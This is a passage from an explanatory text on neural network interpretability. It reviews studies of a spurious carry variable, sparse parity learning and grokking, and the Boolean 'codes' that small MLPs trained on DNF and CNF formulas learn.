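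Sutter and colleagues' most realistic example is the carry in two-digit addition, a Boolean variable that is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Earlier researchers had failed to find it in the language model Llama 3.1 8B using rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed a further linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps then changed the model's answers by ten, much as the algorithm predicts.

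The researchers removed those two dimensions to test whether the model used them. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable for addition, although other parts of the network might have compensated for the loss.

Sutter and colleagues also moved inputs to many points in the plane of these two coordinates and recorded the network's answers. For a variable that the network uses, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produces their answer. For the false carry variable, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

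A simpler safeguard would be to reject any swap that produces activations unlike those of ordinary inputs. This would block the proof of the 2025 theorem, which relies on unused patterns, but it might not catch these linear cases. Sutter and colleagues point out that a swap can produce activations that the network normally produces for other inputs.

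## Sparse parity: finding the few inputs that matter

In sparse parity, most inputs are irrelevant and the network has to find the few that matter, whereas in the two-bit gates and hierarchical equality every input affects the answer. The label is the XOR of k of the n input bits. These k positions are the same for every example, and the other n − k bits are random. Researchers call this task (n, k)-parity, and Glasgow's XOR task with extra bits is the case k = 2.

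The experimenter chooses the k positions, so they can check whether a trained network uses those inputs and ignores the rest. The choice doesn't determine how the network combines the inputs, because there are several ways to compute the parity of as few as three bits.

The mathematics is simpler if we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, because XOR then becomes multiplication. The label is the product of the k relevant bits, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1.

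### Why a partial guess does not help

Suppose there are five bits and the label is x1·x2·x4. Someone who knows that positions 1 and 2 matter might predict x1·x2, which is right only when x4 is 1, or half the time. No rule based on x1, x2, x3 and x5 can do better, because x4 is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the other bits are. For example, x1·x2·x3 includes two of the three correct positions, but it is right only when x3 equals x4, which is also half the time.

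A guess with two correct positions therefore has the same accuracy as a guess with none, so accuracy can't be used to tell which position to change. (40, 3)-parity has 9,880 possible sets of positions. Identifying the right one takes very little data, since a wrong set has only about a one in a million chance of matching 20 random labels. The difficulty is the search, because the number of sets grows roughly as n^k.

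Gradient descent solves the task anyway. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks on sparse parities. The error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, which is close to a theoretical lower bound for methods that learn from noisy averages over the data. Barak and colleagues showed that the networks do not find the right inputs by blind random search, although such a search would take roughly as long and the flat curve might suggest one.

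### The signal in the first gradient

Consider one hidden neuron, ReLU(w1x1 + … + wnxn + b), at the start of training, when the network's output f(x) is close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label. A gradient step changes the weight w_i in proportion to the neuron's output weight times the average over the examples of

y · x_i · A(x),

where A(x) is 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if it is not. Since y is a product of bits and x_i² = 1, there are two cases:

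- If input i is relevant, x_i cancels its own copy in y, and y·x_i is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits.
- If input i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and y·x_i is a product of k + 1 bits.

The step therefore depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a product of k − 1 bits in one case and k + 1 bits in the other. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of A, and the difference between them is called the Fourier gap. For a neuron that adds up many inputs, the coefficient for fewer bits is usually larger.

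Suppose there are five bits, the label is x1·x2, and the neuron has five weights of 1 and no bias, so it is active when at least three bits are 1. The average for w1 is the mean of x2·A(x), which is 3/16. The average for w3 is the mean of x1·x2·x3·A(x), which is −1/16. If the output weight is positive, one training step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones by a third as much. For this kind of neuron, with n odd and k even, the average for a relevant weight is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the size of the average for an irrelevant one. Adding irrelevant bits therefore increases this ratio, although both averages shrink.

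For odd k, a neuron without a bias gives no signal. Flipping every bit switches it between active and inactive but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so the correlations cancel. Adding a bias restores a small signal. In (40, 3)-parity, a neuron with equal weights does best if it is active only when at least 24 of the 40 bits are 1. The average correlation is then about 0.006 for a relevant input and −0.0003 for an irrelevant one. The correlation for a relevant input is about 20 times larger in magnitude, but an average over 1,000 random examples has a typical error of 0.012, which is twice the signal.

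This also explains the long training times. The signal shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and the error of an average over B examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so detecting the signal reliably takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues' proof that MLPs learn the task assumes an even k and batches large enough to measure the gap accurately. Their experiments also worked with small batches, which the proof does not cover. With small batches, the same bias has to build up over many noisy steps.

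*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on the same mechanism but connects each neuron to a pool of only s inputs, which raises the signal to the order of s^(−(k−1)/2). The network must then be wider, because a neuron can detect a relevant input only if its pool contains the other k − 1 relevant inputs. With 40 bits, k = 3 and random pools of ten, only about 6% of the pools contain a given pair of relevant inputs.

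### Progress that accuracy does not show

If the Fourier gap drives learning, something inside the network should change steadily while accuracy is flat. Barak and colleagues tracked the gap and the weights on the relevant inputs, and both showed progress during the plateau. Calculating these two measures requires knowing the k relevant positions. A third measure, the largest distance any single weight has moved from its starting value, can be calculated without them. It rises because training pushes the relevant weights in a consistent direction, while the pushes on the other weights mostly cancel.

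This is good evidence against the random search, which would show no trend before the drop. However, it covers only which inputs the network selects, not how it combines them. A network could amplify the right three weights in every neuron and still combine those inputs in any of several ways.

The length of the plateau also depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4)-parity. With ordinary SGD, the test error had a long plateau, and the paper proposes modifying the gradient to shorten it.

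### Grokking and the two subcircuits

A network trained on a small fixed set of examples can fit all of them long before it does better than chance on new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Barak and colleagues observed it in sparse parity too. If the network instead sees new examples throughout training, it has no fixed set to memorise, and its training and test accuracy rise together.

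Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied what changes inside a network when its test accuracy jumps. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of (40, 3)-parity, using the hinge loss, batches of 32 and weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). They did five runs, each with a new training set and new starting weights, and tested every run on the same 100 inputs. Training accuracy reached 100% early, while test accuracy stayed near chance and then jumped to 100%.

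To find the neurons responsible, they ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them from the smallest upwards. The active subcircuit is the smallest set of remaining neurons that gives the same answer as the full network on every input considered. It shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped, and ended up with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

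They then traced this final set back through training, comparing the average norm (overall weight size) of its neurons with that of all the other neurons and of a random set of equal size. The three averages were similar until shortly before the jump, when the norm of the final set grew rapidly while the other neurons slowly shrank. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out. Around the jump, the final set alone began to reproduce the full network's answers on the test inputs, and the remaining neurons alone became worse at it. The pattern was similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant bits instead of three.

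Merrill and colleagues interpret this as a competition between a dense subcircuit that fits the training examples and a sparse one that computes parity. They chose the final set of neurons because its weights were the largest at the end of training, so these neurons were bound to outgrow the others at some point. The timing of their growth is more informative, because they did not start with a larger average norm and grew just as the network began to generalise.

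They also believe that the growth in norm probably caused the sparse subcircuit to take over, but they did not intervene to test this. They could have tested it directly by shrinking those few neurons shortly before the jump and checking whether the jump came later. The pruning is also not evidence of a unique subcircuit, because it considers only one set of neurons of each size, the ones with the largest weights. Méloux and colleagues tried every subcircuit in much smaller networks and found dozens that were perfect.

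The reason the sparse subcircuit replaces the dense one is less settled. Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training loss is almost zero. A few large neurons that compute the parity can then replace many that each help to fit particular examples. But weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Kumar and colleagues (2024) produced it with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. In their account, the network first fits the data using nearly unchanged random features and learns useful ones only later. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews this and other rival accounts.

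### What the surviving neurons might compute

The perfect test score shows that the trained networks use all three relevant inputs, because a network that used fewer would get about half the test inputs right. It does not show what the six or eight neurons do with those inputs, and Merrill and colleagues only speculate about this based on the number of neurons.

Three bits have eight possible settings. A network can use one AND neuron for each setting, with the output adding the neurons for label 1 and subtracting those for label −1. This design takes eight neurons and resembles a DNF formula. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron version, in which four neurons detect the settings with label 1 and two broader ones push the output down otherwise. They suggest that the trained subcircuits may be variants of these two designs, since those subcircuits also had six or eight neurons.

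Parity can be computed with fewer. With X = x1 + x2 + x3, the network

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for X = 3, 1, −1 and −3. It has four hidden neurons, one of which always outputs the constant 1, and it works by counting. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves the general version, that k + 1 ReLU neurons are enough for a parity of k bits. Merrill and colleagues note that training did not seem to find the four-neuron solution.

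The number of neurons is weak evidence for the DNF reading, because neither six nor eight neurons identifies a particular algorithm. A counting network also has six if training has split two of its neurons into duplicates. A DNF network needs only five: the four detectors for label 1 and a constant neuron that keeps the output negative when no detector is active.

The weights on the three relevant inputs would be much better evidence. In the eight-neuron design, each neuron has a different pattern of signs, such as (1, 1, −1) for when only the third bit is −1. In the counting network, every neuron except the constant one has the pattern (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1). Merrill and colleagues reported norms and outputs but not these patterns, so the algorithm inside their subcircuits is still unknown.

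### Which neurons the margin favours

Theory can predict such patterns, at least for a simplified network. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) removed the biases and replaced ReLU with a function that raises each neuron's weighted sum to the power k. They worked out which of these networks has the largest margin when the total size of the weights is fixed. The margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the correct label and that of the wrong one.

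The margin matters because an earlier theorem connects it to weight decay. As the penalty on the weights becomes very weak, the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest possible margin. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds these networks.

For sparse parity, Morwani and colleagues prove that every active neuron in a maximum-margin network has three properties:

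- Its weights on the irrelevant inputs are exactly zero.
- Its weights on the k relevant inputs are all the same size.
- It raises the score of label 1 if the product of those weights is positive, and that of label −1 if the product is negative.

For k = 3, four such neurons are enough, because

(x1 + x2 + x3)³ − (x1 + x2 − x3)³ − (x1 − x2 + x3)³ − (−x1 + x2 + x3)³ = 24·x1·x2·x3.

For example, when all three bits are 1, the left side is 27 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 24. Every term except the product cancels.

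Morwani and colleagues checked the theorem by training a single network on (10, 4)-parity, with 40 hidden neurons that raise their sums to the fourth power. They used a weight penalty that matches the theorem. After 30,000 steps, the largest neurons had the predicted weights, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum, about 0.61 for k = 4. This is a closer comparison with ground truth than a test score, because it covers the weights on every input, including those that should be zero.

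The theorem doesn't apply directly to the ReLU networks that grokked. In the same paper, the theory for addition modulo a prime predicts that each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. Networks with squared sums matched this prediction almost exactly, but in ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically made up only about 90% of a neuron's total power. A similar approximate match is plausible for parity, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

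Even a perfect match in the input weights would not determine which algorithm the network uses. A ReLU neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −2 is active for only one of the eight settings, so it is an AND neuron from the DNF design. A neuron with the same weights that cubes its sum responds to all eight settings, and computing parity requires adding the outputs of several such neurons.

### Whether the jump is sudden and the subcircuit sparse

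More recent experiments support hidden progress but weaken the case for a sudden switch. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied several grokking tasks, including (40, 3)-parity in an MLP with 1,000 neurons. They analyzed the hidden layer separately from the readout, the final weights that turn its activations into an answer. At various points in training, they measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the two labels in the hidden layer. They also fitted a new readout to the same activations and compared its accuracy with the network's own.

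Across these tasks, the hidden layer improved gradually from early in training, while the network's own readout was biased towards the training examples until the hidden layer was good enough. Useful features therefore started to form before the jump. This is compatible with the norms that Merrill and colleagues measured, since a neuron's weight vector can turn towards the relevant inputs before it becomes large. For modular addition, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) similarly extracted an accurate idealised model from the weights of ReLU networks that had so far only memorised their training data.

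Two other papers from 2026 changed how the network distributes its work among neurons. Leon added brain-inspired mechanisms to an MLP and trained it on sparse parity. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, helped most, followed by removing connections during training. Sparser connections can therefore help a network generalise, though they may not be necessary.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a network can compute sparse parity without a small subcircuit. The task had 20 input bits, three of them relevant, and the learning rule was designed to spread the computation across neurons. With about 2,000 training examples, a measure of how widely the circuit is distributed rose from 0.15 under the ordinary rule to 0.96 under the new one, and test accuracy was 100% under both. The more distributed networks were also more robust to deleting random neurons. With about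 300 examples, the measure rose from 0.08 to 0.89, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.8%.

The low values under the ordinary rule are consistent with the finding that standard training concentrates parity in a few neurons. The high values show that this concentration results from the training method and that the task does not require it. However, these networks generalised without delay, so the experiment does not show whether a network that first memorises its training set could also reach the distributed solution.

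## Reading an OR of ANDs from the weights

Merrill and colleagues did not report the signs of their parity neurons' weights, which could have shown what algorithm the network uses. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on DNF formulas, sorted the weights and biases into positive, negative and zero, and looked for patterns across neurons. Unlike DAS, which has to learn a rotation, their method needs no extra training and, for the most part, no activations. They conclude that these networks compute each clause on several neurons, and that a typical neuron helps compute several clauses.

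### Clauses as codes

A layer can compute x3 AND x6 with the single neuron ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1), or repeat the calculation in several neurons. For example, suppose both inputs have a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 into every other neuron, and every bias is −1. Neurons 4 and 10 then each output 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

The weight matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each input, so the columns for x3 and x6 are now identical. Neurons 4 and 10 compute the feature, which is the truth value of the clause. Adler and colleagues call this set of neurons a feature channel code.

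Repeating a clause across several neurons becomes useful when clauses have to share neurons. Suppose x2 AND x4 uses neurons 1 and 2, while x7 AND x9 uses neurons 2 and 8. If only x2 and x7 are on, neuron 2 outputs 1 although neither clause is true. Neurons 1 and 8 stay at 0, so only one of each clause's two neurons is active, whereas a true clause activates both. The next layer can separate the two cases as long as the clauses don't share too many neurons.

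Adler and Shavit had earlier designed such codes by hand to compute many ANDs with few neurons, and they wanted to know whether gradient descent produces similar ones. A trained network can only match these codes approximately. Its neurons compute a soft AND, ReLU(x3 + x6 − b), where b is positive and the weights on x3 and x6 are only roughly equal.

### Eight clauses in sixteen neurons

The main example has 16 inputs, numbered x0 to x15, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron without a bias. A randomly chosen formula divides the inputs into eight pairs:

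(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR (x2 AND x6) OR (x0 AND x4) OR (x5 AND x12) OR (x7 AND x15) OR (x8 AND x10) OR (x1 AND x14)

The network trained for 2,000 passes over 30,000 random inputs. Half of the inputs made the formula true, and each had between two and six variables on. Only 14,876 of the 65,536 rows of the truth table have that many variables on, so the training data doesn't cover the rest.

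The raw weight matrix looks patternless. Adler and colleagues then put the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive output weight. In every remaining row, the two columns of each pair were almost identical, and the biases were clearly negative, as a soft AND requires. The neurons where both weights are positive form the code. They list three of the eight codes:

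| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Inputs 3 and 11 share all six neurons of their code. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different clauses, and their codes overlap only in neurons 0 and 4. When x3 and x4 are on, those two neurons give some evidence that the formula is true, but much less than the six neurons that respond to x3 and x11.

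Some codes overlap more. The codes for (x3 AND x11) and (x5 AND x12) share three neurons, so turning on x3 and x5 can activate three code neurons without satisfying any clause. Turning on x9 and x13 satisfies a clause and activates four. If the output neuron only counted active code neurons, it would have very little margin between a false input and a true one.

### Evidence against a true label

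The neurons with negative output weights widen that margin. Adler and colleagues call them negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is false. Neurons with positive output weights are positive witnesses.

Neuron 3 is a negative witness with positive weights from x3 and x4 and a negative weight from x11. When x3 and x4 are on, the weights add up and the neuron pushes the output down. When x3 and x11 are on, they largely cancel. Idealised numbers show the effect. Let all the code weights be 1, with biases of −1 and output weights of 1. Let neuron 3 have weights of 1, 1 and −1, no bias, and an output weight of −2:

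| Neurons | x3 and x11 on | x3 and x4 on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 each | 1 each |
| 6, 10, 12 and 15 | 1 each | 0 each |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total at the output | 6 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Adler and colleagues write that the negative witnesses essentially compute an XOR on each pair, since they respond when one variable is on without its partner. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute XOR. The detector network for XOR needs two neurons, one with weights of 1 and −1 and another with the signs reversed, to cover both cases.

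Another reason this network needs at least one negative witness is that its output neuron has no bias, so nothing else can make the logit negative. The missing bias can't be the whole explanation, because negative witnesses also appear in the paper's later networks, which have an output bias.

### Shared neurons with neurons to spare

Some of this network's neurons are polysemantic even though it has enough neurons to compute each clause separately, so superposition, one possible cause of this, doesn't explain them. Neuron 4, for example, belongs to the codes of four clauses: x3 AND x11, x0 AND x4, x7 AND x15, and x1 AND x14. Eight neurons could compute the eight clauses, and a ninth with a constant output could replace the missing bias. The network has 16, one of which contributes little.

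Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to settle into overlapping codes because there are far more ways to arrange them than to give each clause its own neuron. They present this as a hypothesis, and they did not count the two kinds of solution or measure how often training reaches each.

The explanation can't hold for every set-up. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) also studied formulas in which each variable appears once. Their gradient methods converged to compact solutions whose neurons align with individual clauses, even though many other networks would have fitted the training data perfectly. Bronstein and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the whole truth table and used a convex network, which rules out negative witnesses because subtracting a ReLU would break the convexity.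 Either difference might explain why the neurons stayed separate, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

Whatever its cause, the sharing in Adler and colleagues' network means that a neuron's mixed responses do not by themselves show that a network has run out of capacity.

### Recovering the formula

If the inputs of a clause have matching columns, it should be possible to read the pairs from the weights without knowing the formula. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every first-layer weight, correlated each column with all the others, and paired each input with the one whose column had the highest correlation with its own. Taking absolute values lets both kinds of neuron count towards the match, because the weights of paired inputs tend to have the same sign in positive witnesses and opposite signs in negative ones.

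They varied the number of training examples and the size of the hidden layer, with the formula growing to match the layer. For each setting they trained networks on ten random formulas. With enough examples, the procedure almost always recovered the entire formula. This took roughly as many examples as the network needed to reach a small error on new inputs, so the pairs became readable from the weights as the network learned to generalise. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since 16 inputs can be paired in 2,027,025 ways.

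This tests the method against a known formula, and more strictly than usual, because a formula without negations has only one DNF with no redundant parts. A method that returns different pairs is therefore wrong. But most of the answer is built into the procedure, which assumes that the formula consists of pairs and would assign a partner to every input of any network. It also discards the signs, so it can recover which variables are paired but can't tell an OR of ANDs from an AND of ORs over the same pairs.

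The biases help distinguish AND from OR, because an AND neuron needs a negative bias, while ReLU(x1 + x2), with no bias, is positive whenever x1 OR x2 is true. Adler and colleagues compared networks trained on formulas like the one above with networks trained on the OR of all 16 inputs. Over ten runs, the average bias of the positive witnesses was −0.61 for the formulas and 0.008 for the 16-input OR.

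Their most complete extraction comes from a larger task with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, in which the network must detect whether any four neighbouring inputs are all on. The answer is an OR of 125 ANDs, one for each starting position. They defined a position's code as the set of positive witnesses with positive weights on the four inputs starting there. Codes contained 12.8 neurons on average, all with negative biases, and two codes shared 2.4 neurons on average.

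Adler and colleagues then used these codes to locate the runs of four in new inputs, given only the hidden activations of the positive witnesses. In 33 of 40 examples printed in the paper, the method found exactly the right positions or correctly found none. The network was trained only on yes-or-no labels, so this is good evidence that its hidden layer represents the clauses separately. The account is incomplete, though, because the decoding rule includes an unexplained constant of 1.9 and the code neurons supplied only about 64% of the measured contributions.

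### Sign patterns in four-variable clauses

Adler and colleagues tested how codes change as the formula gets longer and the network stays the same size. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. The formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses of four variables each, and variables could appear in more than one clause. For each combination, they used ten random formulas, with 20,000 training examples per formula.

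The experimenters constructed the examples instead of sampling rows of the truth table at random. For each true example, they picked a clause, turned on its four variables and sometimes turned on one or two more. For each false example, they turned on only three of a clause's four variables, along with other variables that didn't complete any clause.

Each neuron has four weights for each clause, which Adler and colleagues classify by sign. 4P means four positive weights, 3N1P means three negative and one positive, and so on. If every sign were a coin flip, 4P would turn up once in 16. As a baseline, they generated random matrices with the same proportions of positive neurons and positive weights as the trained networks. The trained networks differed from them as follows:

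| Pattern | Frequency with coin-flip signs | In positive witnesses | In negative witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4P | 1 in 16 | Far above the baseline with few clauses, still above it with 64 | Below the baseline |
| 3P1N | 4 in 16 | Below with few clauses, slightly above with many | Below the baseline |
| 2P2N | 6 in 16 | Below the baseline | Most common with many clauses |
| 3N1P | 4 in 16 | Below with few clauses, slightly above with many | Strongest signal with few clauses |
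| 4N | 1 in 16 | Above until about 30 clauses | Below the baseline |

With 64 neurons and four clauses, the 4P pattern appeared an average of 14 times per clause among the positive witnesses. About half the neurons were positive witnesses, so random signs would have produced about two. This excess is the strongest quantitative evidence for the codes. The rise of 2P2N in crowded networks is weaker evidence, because 2P2N is also the most common pattern in random weights.

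The 3N1P pattern makes sense as a detector of near misses, where three of the four variables are on. Adler and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights 2, −1, −1 and −1 and a bias of 1. When all four variables are on, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and the neuron stays off. If one of the variables with a negative weight is off, the sum is 1 and the neuron lowers the output. If the variable with the positive weight is off, the sum is −2 and the neuron stays off, so it detects only three of the four near misses. To detect the fourth, the network needs another neuron with its positive weight on a different variable.

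The pattern would be much less useful without so many near misses in the training data. Adler and colleagues say the choice of examples strongly affects how often each pattern appears but doesn't change the general trends. It also affects which kinds of neurons form. When 90% of the examples were true instead of 50%, very few neurons became negative witnesses.

The codes also handle negated variables. In a network trained on (x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28) OR (NOT x10 AND x19 AND x22 AND x23), the code neurons had positive weights from the plain variables and a negative weight from the negated one. With x8, x17, x20 and x1 on, the output was 0.9999. With x28 on instead of x1, the output fell to 0.0015, because x28 suppressed the code neurons and activated negative witnesses.

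### Which patterns come first

Adler and colleagues also counted the patterns during training, averaging over ten networks with 32 hidden neurons trained on four-clause formulas. At the start, all the patterns occurred about as often as they would in random coin flips. The number of 4P patterns in the positive witnesses rose sharply within the first pass through the data and stopped rising after the second.

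At that point the error was still around 55%, no better than guessing. In the negative witnesses, 2P2N patterns first became more common, then 3N1P patterns replaced them, and the error disappeared only during that replacement. As with sparse parity, part of the mechanism formed before accuracy improved. This sequence suggests that the positive codes were not enough for this task, but it doesn't prove that the 3N1P patterns caused the improvement, because the sizes of the weights and the biases were also changing.

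Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, traced individual codes back to the random starting weights of similar networks. The places that ended up with a complete pattern had usually started close to one, often with at most one wrong sign. But places that started close tended not to develop a complete pattern if their neuron already had many other near-complete ones, which suggests that clauses compete for neurons.

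### How many codes fit

In all three network sizes, training error began to accumulate when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. By then, the average number of 4P patterns per clause had fallen to between 1.5 and 2. Error also rose in step with the number of clauses that had no 4P pattern. Overlap between codes did not appear to cause the failure.

Adler and colleagues explain the onset with a packing argument. A positive witness can't have only positive weights, because it would then respond to any four active variables, whether or not they belonged to one clause. In practice about half its weights are positive. Let j be the number of hidden neurons, ℓ the number of inputs, k the number of clauses and ρ the share of neurons that are positive witnesses. The estimate then takes four steps:

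1. There are ρj positive witnesses with about ℓ/2 positive weights each, which makes ρjℓ/2 positive weights.
2. Each 4P pattern uses four of them, so there is room for about ρjℓ/8 patterns.
3. Divided among k clauses, that is ρjℓ/(8k) patterns per clause.
4. About half the neurons are positive witnesses, so ρ = 1/2 and the estimate becomes jℓ/(16k).

For j = k = ℓ = 32, this gives 32 · 32/(16 · 32) = 2 patterns per clause. Adler and colleagues report measuring almost exactly two, although they cite the plot for random weights for this result, presumably by mistake.

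The estimate is a useful rule of thumb but not a strict limit, because it assumes that each positive weight serves only one clause. With 32 clauses and 32 inputs, the average variable belongs to four. This simplification matters more as the Boolean formula grows. With 64 clauses and 32 neurons, the estimate is one pattern per clause. Coin flips would also produce one on average, since each of the 16 positive witnesses has a 1 in 16 chance of matching a given clause. Agreement with the estimate at 64 clauses is therefore not evidence of efficient packing, and for longer formulas the estimate would fall below chance. The result at 32 clauses is more informative because training produced about twice as many patterns as coin flips would.

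The most crowded networks still classify most inputs correctly, probably with the help of incomplete patterns such as 3P1N. In Adler and colleagues' plot, training error peaks near 12%, against 50% for guessing, even though the estimate for 16 neurons and 64 clauses is only half a pattern per clause. Their conclusion that the networks have no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit therefore seems too strong.

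Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested the effect of crowding more directly. They started with a network of eight hidden neurons and a formula with eight separate clauses of four variables. Only four of the clauses had clear codes, and test accuracy was 78.7%. They then split each neuron into two, each with half of the original's inputs, and pruned small weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. When the split kept each clause's inputs together, accuracy after further training was 99.4% and all eight clauses had clear codes. A random split gave 88.7%, even though it keeps a clause's four inputs on the same new neuron only about one time in ten.

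This supports the view that clauses sharing a neuron interfere with each other. It also shows that the packing argument is incomplete. Its estimate depends on the number of positive weights, so if half the weights stay positive, it gives two patterns per clause both before and after the split. But accuracy changed by more than 20 points, so the number of neurons that share those weights also matters.

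### An AND of ORs, learned through De Morgan's law

A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of OR clauses. Adler and colleagues trained the 16-input network on a CNF formula with eight two-variable clauses, beginning (x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12). They expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and the output neuron to combine them with AND.

Instead, most hidden neurons turned out to be negative witnesses, with matching negative weights from the two inputs of a clause. Such a neuron computes a soft version of ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which is 1 only when both inputs are off. One active code is enough to pull the output below zero, so the network computes

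NOT((NOT x3 AND NOT x11) OR (NOT x9 AND NOT x12) OR …),

which De Morgan's laws show to be the same function. In other words, the network learned a DNF formula for the cases where the answer is 0.

Adler and colleagues had not expected this, but it suits the arithmetic of ReLU. A single ReLU neuron can compute NOR exactly, as ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), but not OR. The expected design can also fail at the output. If the hidden neurons computed ReLU(x1 + x2), a clause with both variables on would contribute 2 and could make up for another clause with none on. With NOR neurons, any false clause produces a signal that the others can't cancel.

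Knowing the formula behind the labels can mislead a researcher. Someone who looked for OR neurons here because the labels came from ORs would have found none, and might have concluded that the network had no readable structure. Adler and colleagues report very consistent results for other random CNF formulas of this kind, and see a tendency for networks to learn DNF formulas rather than CNF ones.

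These codes also depend on the training data. Each variable was on with probability 0.75, and some code neurons had negative biases where the design requires positive ones. Positive weights from other inputs compensated for this, since most inputs were usually on. If every input were off, all eight clauses would be false, but a neuron with a negative bias would give no signal.

### What an intervention would add

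All this evidence comes from weights, behaviour on chosen inputs, and correlations between patterns and error. Adler and colleagues did not set or remove individual neurons to test whether the codes work as described.

Their lists of neurons imply specific predictions that such an experiment could test. Removing neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 from the first network should leave no positive evidence for x3 AND x11. It should weaken x9 AND x13, which would keep two of its four neurons (8 and 14), and x5 AND x12, which would keep two of its five (8 and 9). Removing six other neurons should produce a different pattern of errors. A clause with six code neurons might also survive the loss of any one of them, which would help explain why searches for subcircuits find so many that work.

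*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a related network, an MLP that computes the ReLU of many inputs, each of which activates its own set of neurons. The test moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another. The network then gave the output for the second input, so the result depended on which neurons were active rather than on their exact activations. The same test would suit the Boolean networks, where two clauses could exchange activations.

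For DNF networks, the nearest equivalents change the weights. When Bebchuk and Shavit kept only the largest quarter of one network's first-layer weights, the number of codes fell and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 72.5%. That fits the theory, but removing three quarters of a layer's weights would damage almost any mechanism. The networks that Kong and colleagues split were trained further, so their improvement doesn't show what the original codes were doing either.

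A code describes one trained network, and another network can compute the same formula about as well with its codes on different neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit retrained networks of 32 neurons from the same starting weights with half of the first-layer weights removed. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 76.7% compared with 77.1%, but only 53% of the original codes reappeared on the same neurons.

### Layers that mix the inputs

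Reading codes from the weights works because each column belongs to one known variable. In a deeper network, each column of a later layer's weight matrix belongs to a neuron in the previous layer, and that neuron may carry several features. Adler and colleagues propose treating every weight matrix as a product CD, where D separates the features that the previous layer mixed together and C assigns each one to its new code. They aim to undo the mixing layer by layer until the codes become visible.

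They tested this on networks with an extra linear layer C0 in front, which mixes the variables before they reach the hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights W1 then look patternless, as Bebchuk and Shavit illustrate, but the codes are visible again in the product W1C0. For an input x, the hidden neurons receive W1(C0x) = (W1C0)x, so the product gives each variable's total weight into each neuron.

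This works because there is no nonlinearity between the two layers. With a ReLU in between, a variable's effect depends on which neurons are active, and no single matrix product describes it for every input. Adler and colleagues' scheme leaves out nonlinearities and biases, and they call their results preliminary. They also examined networks with several outputs, where a neuron can be a positive witness for one output and a negative witness for another.

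Codes in larger models, if they exist, may look different. Bebchuk and Shavit regard the 4P and 3N1P patterns as specific to this DNF task. They also expect that looking for codes in larger or less discrete models would first require a learned list of features, which a transformer's raw weights don't provide.

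## Computing every pairwise AND with fewer neurons than pairs

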